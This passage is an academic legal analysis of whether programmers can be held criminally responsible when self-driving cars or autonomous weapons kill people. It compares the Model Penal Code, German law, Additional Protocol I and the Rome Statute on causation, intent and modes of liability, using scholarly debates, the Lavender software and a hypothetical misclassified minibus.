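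Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (SIPRI, 2022) suggested that designers could list possible failures during development and categorise them as accidents or errors, which would make it easier to decide later whether someone is responsible. Such a list would show what the team foresaw, but it should not settle the legal question, since developers would have an interest in calling their mistakes accidents.

Bo's argument also risks being circular. She says that programmers may be responsible because they control certain risks, but she counts a risk as under their control if they could foresee it and had a duty to prevent it. Control then adds nothing to the argument beyond foresight and duty. This matters because a person can foresee a danger and have a duty to prevent it without being able to. Suppose an engineer in charge of tracking had warned that the software forgot people's positions, asked for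 more time to fix it, and been overruled. That engineer foresaw the danger and had a duty to prevent it, but could not stop the test.

The approach Bo takes from Cupido deals with this case because it requires the power to avoid the danger. Bo quotes this requirement but leaves it out of her own summary of the conditions, where she should restore it as a separate requirement. A prosecutor would then have to prove control with evidence, for example of who could change the code or delay its release.

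### Code written in peacetime

For a war crime, the causal link must also connect the programmer to an armed conflict. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that if an autonomous weapon fails, its programmer in principle cannot be responsible for a war crime. Her reason is that programmers usually work in peacetime, and their work has no link to the specific conflict in which an army later uses the weapon. She adds that the same is true of weapons in general.

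Bo replies that a programmer's control continues when the weapon is in use. She cites Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who wrote in 2014 that developers may control how a weapon behaves in specific situations as well as the general range of things it can do. McFarland and McCormack also thought that existing statutes and case law might present significant obstacles to convicting developers.

Bo's reply does not fully meet Gaeta's objection, because the programmer's conduct itself must be linked to the conflict, and a programmer's influence can last much longer than the conduct. If someone finished the targeting software in 2022 and a war began in 2025, the software may still determine what the weapon attacks, but the programming took place before the war. Bo's argument is stronger for a programmer who changes target parameters during the war, because that is new conduct.

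The law of war might itself apply to the programming stage. SIPRI describes it as unresolved whether the duty to take precautions applies only at the moment of attack or also to earlier phases. The argument for the wider reading is that the duty of constant care covers "the conduct of military operations", not just attacks. But even if a state breaches this duty through bad programming, the programmer has not necessarily committed a war crime.

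Gaeta suggests another possible basis for criminal responsibility in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If that obligation also applied to the individuals who study or develop the weapon, they might be criminally responsible for a serious failure to carry it out. Gaeta says this idea still needs to be verified and explored. It would also punish the failure to check the weapon, whereas Bo's subject is responsibility for the later attack.

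### Failing to warn, repair or stop

The timing problem looks different if the programmer is charged with a failure to act. A programmer who learns during a war that a drone mistakes ambulances for military lorries, and sends no warning or repair, has failed to act during the war.

Some legal systems treat such a failure as equivalent to committing the crime, a doctrine known as commission by omission. Section 13 of the German criminal code allows this only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the result. Bo notes that causation then becomes hypothetical, because the court must decide what would have happened if the person had acted. For a missing repair, the prosecution would have to show that the programmer could have finished it in time, that the army would have installed it and that the drone would then not have hit the ambulance.

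German judges have accepted a comparable duty for makers of ordinary products. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers who had failed to recall a leather spray after customers reported breathing problems. Those managers had the power to order a recall, but a programmer may only be able to report the fault to someone else.

Bo only briefly discusses a programmer's failure to give instructions or warnings, and classifies it as negligence, which belongs to the mental element. This seems wrong, because failing to warn is conduct, and it can be careless or deliberate. The classification matters for weapons because Bo accepts that negligence is not enough for a war crime, but a programmer who knew about the ambulances and deliberately kept quiet was not merely negligent.

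Bo's 2023 article on omissions concerns users and commanders who fail to stop an autonomous weapon. According to the Asser Institute (2023), she asks whether they had a legal duty and the capacity to act, and she justifies their responsibility by their control, meaning their ability to supervise the weapon, intervene and halt it. An operator who has launched a drone with no data link would lack the capacity to act. Bo had been working towards this position since her 2020 blog post, which called for a treaty that would turn meaningful human control into legal duties on individuals (Asser Institute, 2020). She warned that the responsibility gap could be wider than people had acknowledged wherever the law does not accept commission by omission for these war crimes.

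In the 2023 article, control is a practical ability that a court can check, which makes it a better concept than the one in the chapter on programmers. It would distinguish a developer who can still send updates to a weapon from one who handed over the code years ago and has no access to it. But the duty to act would still be a problem, because the law of war places its duties on the parties to the conflict and their forces, and a civilian engineer's contract with a manufacturer is a weak substitute for such a duty.

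### Whose attack, and what if nobody can explain it?

Proving that faulty code caused an attack may still not prove that the programmer carried it out. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, Bo cites Gaeta for the point that it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system failure is the user's act. Gaeta raises that question but concludes that the person who uses the weapon always performs the act of attacking, even if the weapon fails and hits civilians, just as when an ordinary missile goes astray. The failure does not make the attack someone else's act, though it may mean that the user lacked the necessary intent.

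If Gaeta is right, a programmer who did not use the weapon would be hard to treat as the direct perpetrator of a crime defined as directing an attack, however strong the causal link. The prosecution would have to show that the programmer committed the crime jointly with the user or helped the user to commit it. But Gaeta also observes, in Bo's favor, that "directing" an attack seems to include every step in deciding on it, whereas "launching" seems to cover only the actual use of force. "Directing" could therefore cover a programmer who sets the target parameters for a particular operation, though not plausibly one who trained the general object-recognition software.

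Bo made a larger concession in 2025, writing that a causation test "may be impossible to undertake", depending on the AI method, because the system is a black box. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) also notes that even developers often cannot fully explain how an advanced system produced a given output.

This concession is broader than it needs to be. Investigators can feed recorded sensor data into a neural network they cannot interpret and see whether a different version would have braked. In the leather spray case, the German court accepted that the product had caused the injuries although nobody had identified the harmful ingredient, because the evidence excluded other causes. Opacity is a more serious obstacle when the prosecution must connect the failure to one person's decision and show that this person could have foreseen the result. In Tempe,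 investigators could point to an explicit rule for discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions. If a network trained on recorded driving had made the same mistake, there might have been no rule written by an engineer for them to find.

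## What the programmer must have known or foreseen

A programmer whose work caused a death is guilty only if they also had the state of mind that the crime requires. Cars and weapons differ most on this point, because carelessness can be enough to convict someone for a death on the road but not for a war crime. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo expects most of these deaths to be unintended, since programmers rarely set out to kill civilians. The law of war crimes is therefore least able to cover the cases most likely to reach a court.

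### Fault on the road

Under section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk is reckless, and overlooking one is negligent, only if the lapse is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation.

Bo's summary of the Code leaves out the gross deviation requirement, which gives programmers considerable protection. All large programs contain faults, and engineers know this when they release them. A prosecutor would have to show that the defendant took far less care than a reasonable engineer would, and that the benefits of releasing the software did not justify the risk.

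Under section 212, it is enough that a person foresees a possible death and accepts it, which German lawyers call dolus eventualis. Someone who foresees the same death but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. Bo's claim that dolus eventualis would cover the situations that recklessness covers is too broad. An engineer who knew that a braking fault might kill, but sincerely believed that it wouldn't, could be reckless under the American code but only negligent in Germany.

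Negligent killing under section 222 requires only an ordinary breach of the duty of care, not gross carelessness, as long as the death was foreseeable and avoidable. A German court could therefore convict some engineers whom an American jury would have to acquit.

### Fault in war

Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to have acted wilfully. Under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which Coco (2026) quotes in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, a person acts wilfully if he is uncertain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening", while "ordinary negligence or lack of foresight" is not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal followed this reading in several judgments, including those on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The commentary calls this attitude recklessness, but because it involves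 acceptance, it is closer to German dolus eventualis than to American recklessness.

The Rome Statute is stricter. Unless a provision states otherwise, article 30 requires intent and knowledge. The defendant must mean to cause a consequence, such as a death, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required near certainty.

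In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Bo considers a weapon programmed to attack a tank that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. She thinks both the Protocol and the Rome Statute cover an operator who was practically certain that this would happen and let the attack continue. If the operator only foresaw the risk, the Protocol may still apply, but the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, and scholars disagree about whether it covers dolus eventualis. Bo traces that disagreement to the International Criminal Court's current reading of "intentionality", citing its 2014 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. Those who think the Statute excludes dolus eventualis can point to its words "will occur", which hardly describe a consequence that only might occur.

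Even practical certainty may not be enough. In her 2025 reply to Heller, Bo cites a 2008 decision in the Katanga proceedings for the view that war crimes of this kind require direct intent. If direct intent means that the attacker's purpose must be to hit civilians, knowing that the weapon will hit them is not enough, and her two accounts conflict.

Indiscriminate attacks make the problem worse. International courts treat them as a form of attacking civilians, but Bo's 2022 post points out that the two differ. Someone who attacks civilians aims at them, while someone who attacks indiscriminately fails to aim properly and usually only risks hitting them. A programmer who releases software that cannot tell buses from tanks is much more like the indiscriminate attacker, yet a prosecutor would have to prove intent to attack civilians.

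The remaining gap in the post concerns people who fail to stop an attack. The Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, but the drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions. Scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

Bo had already proposed a partial solution in her 2021 article on the mental element (summarised in Asser Institute, 2021). Courts could read the intent requirement to include dolus eventualis and recklessness, which would let them convict people who knowingly accept the risk of killing civilians. But she warned that even these lower standards would not be met in most cases where people work with such machines, because the machine changes how its users perceive and think about the risk.

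This warning applies less to programmers. An officer may have seconds to judge a target that software has proposed, but a programmer usually has months to assess the software, and has test results that record how often it fails. A lower standard might therefore lead to more convictions of programmers than of the operators Bo had in mind.

### A minibus in the dust

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the standard of knowledge or foresight required. Suppose a company trains a model to recognise vehicles and sells it for use in both cars and drones. In blowing dust, the model misclassifies a white minibus. In the car, it classifies the minibus as empty road, and the car drives into it, killing a passenger. In the drone, it classifies the minibus as a military lorry, and the drone attacks, also killing a passenger. The same programmer was responsible for testing the model in both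 products.

The table gives the likely result for four states of mind, assuming that the prosecution has proved causation and, for the drone, that the court accepts the link to the war and treats the programmer as a perpetrator.

| What the programmer knew | Car, Model Penal Code | Car, German law | Drone, Additional Protocol I | Drone, Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practically certain that the error would kill | Murder | Intentional killing, or murder if aggravated | Guilty | Probably guilty, unless the court requires a purpose to hit civilians |
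| Aware of the risk | Manslaughter, if disregarding it was a gross deviation | Intentional killing if the programmer accepted the death, otherwise negligent killing | Guilty if the programmer accepted the possibility | Probably not guilty, though disputed if the programmer accepted the possibility |
| Unaware, but should have known | Negligent homicide, if the failure was a gross deviation | Negligent killing | Not guilty | Not guilty |
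| Could not have known | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The most important difference arises when the programmer knew of the risk. Suppose the programmer read a test report showing that the model misreads some vehicles in dust, and released the model anyway. That report could support a manslaughter conviction in the car case, but the International Criminal Court would probably acquit the same person in the drone case.

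The war standards also give programmers a reason not to test. A programmer who never tests the model in dust won't know about the problem and so cannot be guilty under either treaty, while a more careful colleague who runs the test and then gives in to pressure to release the model might be. For self-driving cars, liability for negligence removes most of this advantage, because a court can convict a programmer for failing to test.

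### How specific the foresight must be

Almost any accident can count as foreseeable if a court describes it broadly enough, or as unforeseeable if the description includes every detail. In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend take a broad view. They argue that people who release a self-teaching machine can foresee that it may get out of control, so its unpredictability does not excuse them.

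On its own, this would make every accident with a learning machine foreseeable. The three scholars therefore limit liability for negligence to people who failed to take reasonable measures to control the risk, such as testing the machine properly and monitoring it after its release. They also think that society may come to accept some of the remaining danger as normal, given the technology's benefits.

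Bo relies instead on her two conditions. For deep learning, the first concerns "that specific risk" rather than the general danger of a learning machine. Under either approach, a programmer would be acquitted if they tested the model thoroughly and missed an error that no reasonable test would have found. The approaches differ if nobody tested the model. Under Bo's approach, the prosecutor would have to show that the programmer could have foreseen trouble with dust, whereas under the other, the lack of testing is already a breach of duty, and the prosecutor would mainly have to show that testing would have prevented the death. That second approach seems better for road deaths because programmers don't benefit from their ignorance, but it doesn't help with war crimes because it is a theory of negligence.

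For war crimes, the difficulty is deciding what counts as certainty. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) discusses Lavender, software that the Israeli army has used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The army reportedly began to use it widely once it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If each name has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that a list of fifty names contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. Someone who knows the error rate can therefore be practically certain that the list contains a mistake and still think that each name on it is probably correct.

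A court could hardly treat this statistical certainty as enough in every case. Any large carmaker is practically certain that its cars will kill someone, and the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge, unlike its definition of recklessness, makes no allowance for justified risks. Taken literally, that definition would make selling ordinary cars murder. But a court also cannot expect a programmer to foresee a particular minibus on a particular afternoon.

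A sensible middle course is to require the programmer to have foreseen the type of failure and the conditions that produce it, such as misidentifying vehicles in dust. The case of Milomir Stakić, a Bosnian Serb official, offers some support for this. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that he had reconciled himself to the likelihood of serious harm when he let convicted criminals escort Muslim prisoners. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, notes that nobody could have foreseen which prisoner would suffer what harm, and would apply the same reasoning to programmers.

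Coco describes a version of this that could satisfy even the Rome Statute. Some scholars would find the required knowledge if someone deploys a system in an environment that differs from the one it was trained in, and where it predictably fails. A programmer who trained the model only on clear weather, and knew that the customer wanted it for a desert war, might come close to having that knowledge. Coco also cites *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, for the suggestion that courts should judge users by what they knew of a system's expected effects in a specific operation, rather than require detailed technical knowledge. This is reasonable for users, but a programmer often knows the software in detail and very little about the operation.

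### Routes that Bo leaves aside

A prosecutor who cannot prove that the programmer committed the crime might argue that the programmer helped somebody else commit it. Coco explains that under the Rome Statute an aider must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which few programmers do. Customary international law, as the Yugoslavia tribunal applied it, is more promising for the prosecutor because the aider need only contribute substantially and know that they are assisting a crime. The help may come long before the crime and from far away.

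But a programmer can aid a war crime only if the user commits one. If the officer who launched the drone honestly mistook the minibus for a military lorry, the officer committed no war crime for the programmer to aid. Aiding would be a realistic charge if, for example, a commander deliberately sent the drone over a busy civilian road in a dust storm and a programmer who knew of the plan kept the software running.

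The International Criminal Court could convict the programmer as a joint perpetrator only if a common plan was virtually certain to lead to a crime and would have failed without the programmer's contribution. Coco imagines an analyst who hides a targeting system's errors, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who orders the strike. Joint perpetration would cover a conspiracy among people who all know what they are doing, but not ordinary software development.

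Winter instead uses the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which the Yugoslavia tribunal used to convict members of a group for crimes outside the group's plan. The programmer would have to share a criminal purpose with the others and contribute significantly to it. A further crime must have been a natural and foreseeable consequence, and the programmer must have known that it was possible. Winter would presume that military programmers could foresee such crimes and that general commercial developers could not, and would make no presumption about defence contractors. Programmers who worked on target recognition would also be more likely to know of the danger than those who worked on navigation.

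The weak point is the shared purpose. Winter first says the plan itself must be illegal, but later describes the common purpose of military programmers as preparing to fight enemy forces, which is usually lawful. Without a criminal plan, the doctrine does not apply, however foreseeable the deaths were. The Rome Statute does not contain this form of liability, and the war crimes court in Cambodia rejected it because the law of the 1970s did not support it.

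Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict as accessories the people who knowingly contributed to its unlawful attacks. A programmer would have to know that the system carried a substantial risk of unlawful harm and go ahead anyway. They base this on the case of Katanga, whom the court convicted as an accessory for supplying weapons and support to fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro.

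The comparison is strained because Katanga helped people who intended to commit crimes. The court convicted him under a provision that refers to a "group of persons" with a common purpose, but software is not a person and has no purpose of its own. Liability for knowing contributions also leaves programmers an incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works, though Scharf and Bazzy say their approach would remove it. A programmer who avoids learning about the dust problem does not contribute knowingly.

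Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal would cover careless programmers. The Rome Statute holds military commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about, and Scharf and Bazzy would treat the software as a "digital subordinate" and developers as some of its commanders. Coco objects that a weapon is a tool, and that the rule requires subordinates capable of committing crimes. A court would have to read "commander" and "subordinate" very broadly to convict a software engineer on this basis.

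In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes shifting the burden of proof instead. A court would presume that commanders who authorised high-risk targeting software, or failed to prevent its use, were reckless unless they showed that they had taken due care. Cho does not apply this to programmers, but if a court did, the programmer in the example would have to produce evidence of adequate testing in dust, which would reward testing. However, recklessness is generally not enough under the Rome Statute, so presuming it would not secure a conviction. Article 67 also protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof. States would probably have to amend the treaty to overcome these obstacles.

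### Honest mistakes

All these proposals assume that it is a problem if nobody answers for a machine's mistake. Kevin Jon Heller disputed this in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). A soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller concludes that the responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

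Bo concedes in reply that the law already leaves many mistakes unpunished, but she denies that this is inevitable. She quotes the scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how commanders, analysts and intelligence officers can each blame someone else's part of the process when a strike kills civilians. Software adds more people they can blame.

She also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because people and software increasingly produce errors together. She cites a +972 Magazine report in which one source said that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender software had marked, mostly to check that the target was male. If such a strike kills the wrong person, it makes little sense to ask whether a human or a machine made the mistake. There are also no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets without such software.

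The reply answers only part of the objection. If nobody knows how often soldiers make mistakes, Bo cannot show that machines will widen the gap any more than Heller can show that they will narrow it. Her claim that states should not accept the existing gap is a moral argument for changing the law of war crimes in general. Heller could agree with it and still deny that autonomous weapons pose a special problem.

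Bo could make a stronger argument from her remarks on the speed and scale of targeting with AI. If software halves the rate of mistakes but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises by half. Heller's comparison therefore has to include how often armies attack as well as how accurately.

The comparison with an honest soldier also fits only some programmers. It fits one who could not have known about the dust, and perhaps one who carelessly failed to test for it. But a soldier's mistake is usually a single judgement under pressure, whereas a fault in a model is in every copy, and someone may have read about it in a test report months before the attack. A programmer who knew of the fault and released the model anyway did not make an honest mistake. To convict that programmer, the International Criminal Court would have to accept dolus eventualis,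 and that change would also apply to a pilot who knowingly takes the same risk with an ordinary bomb.
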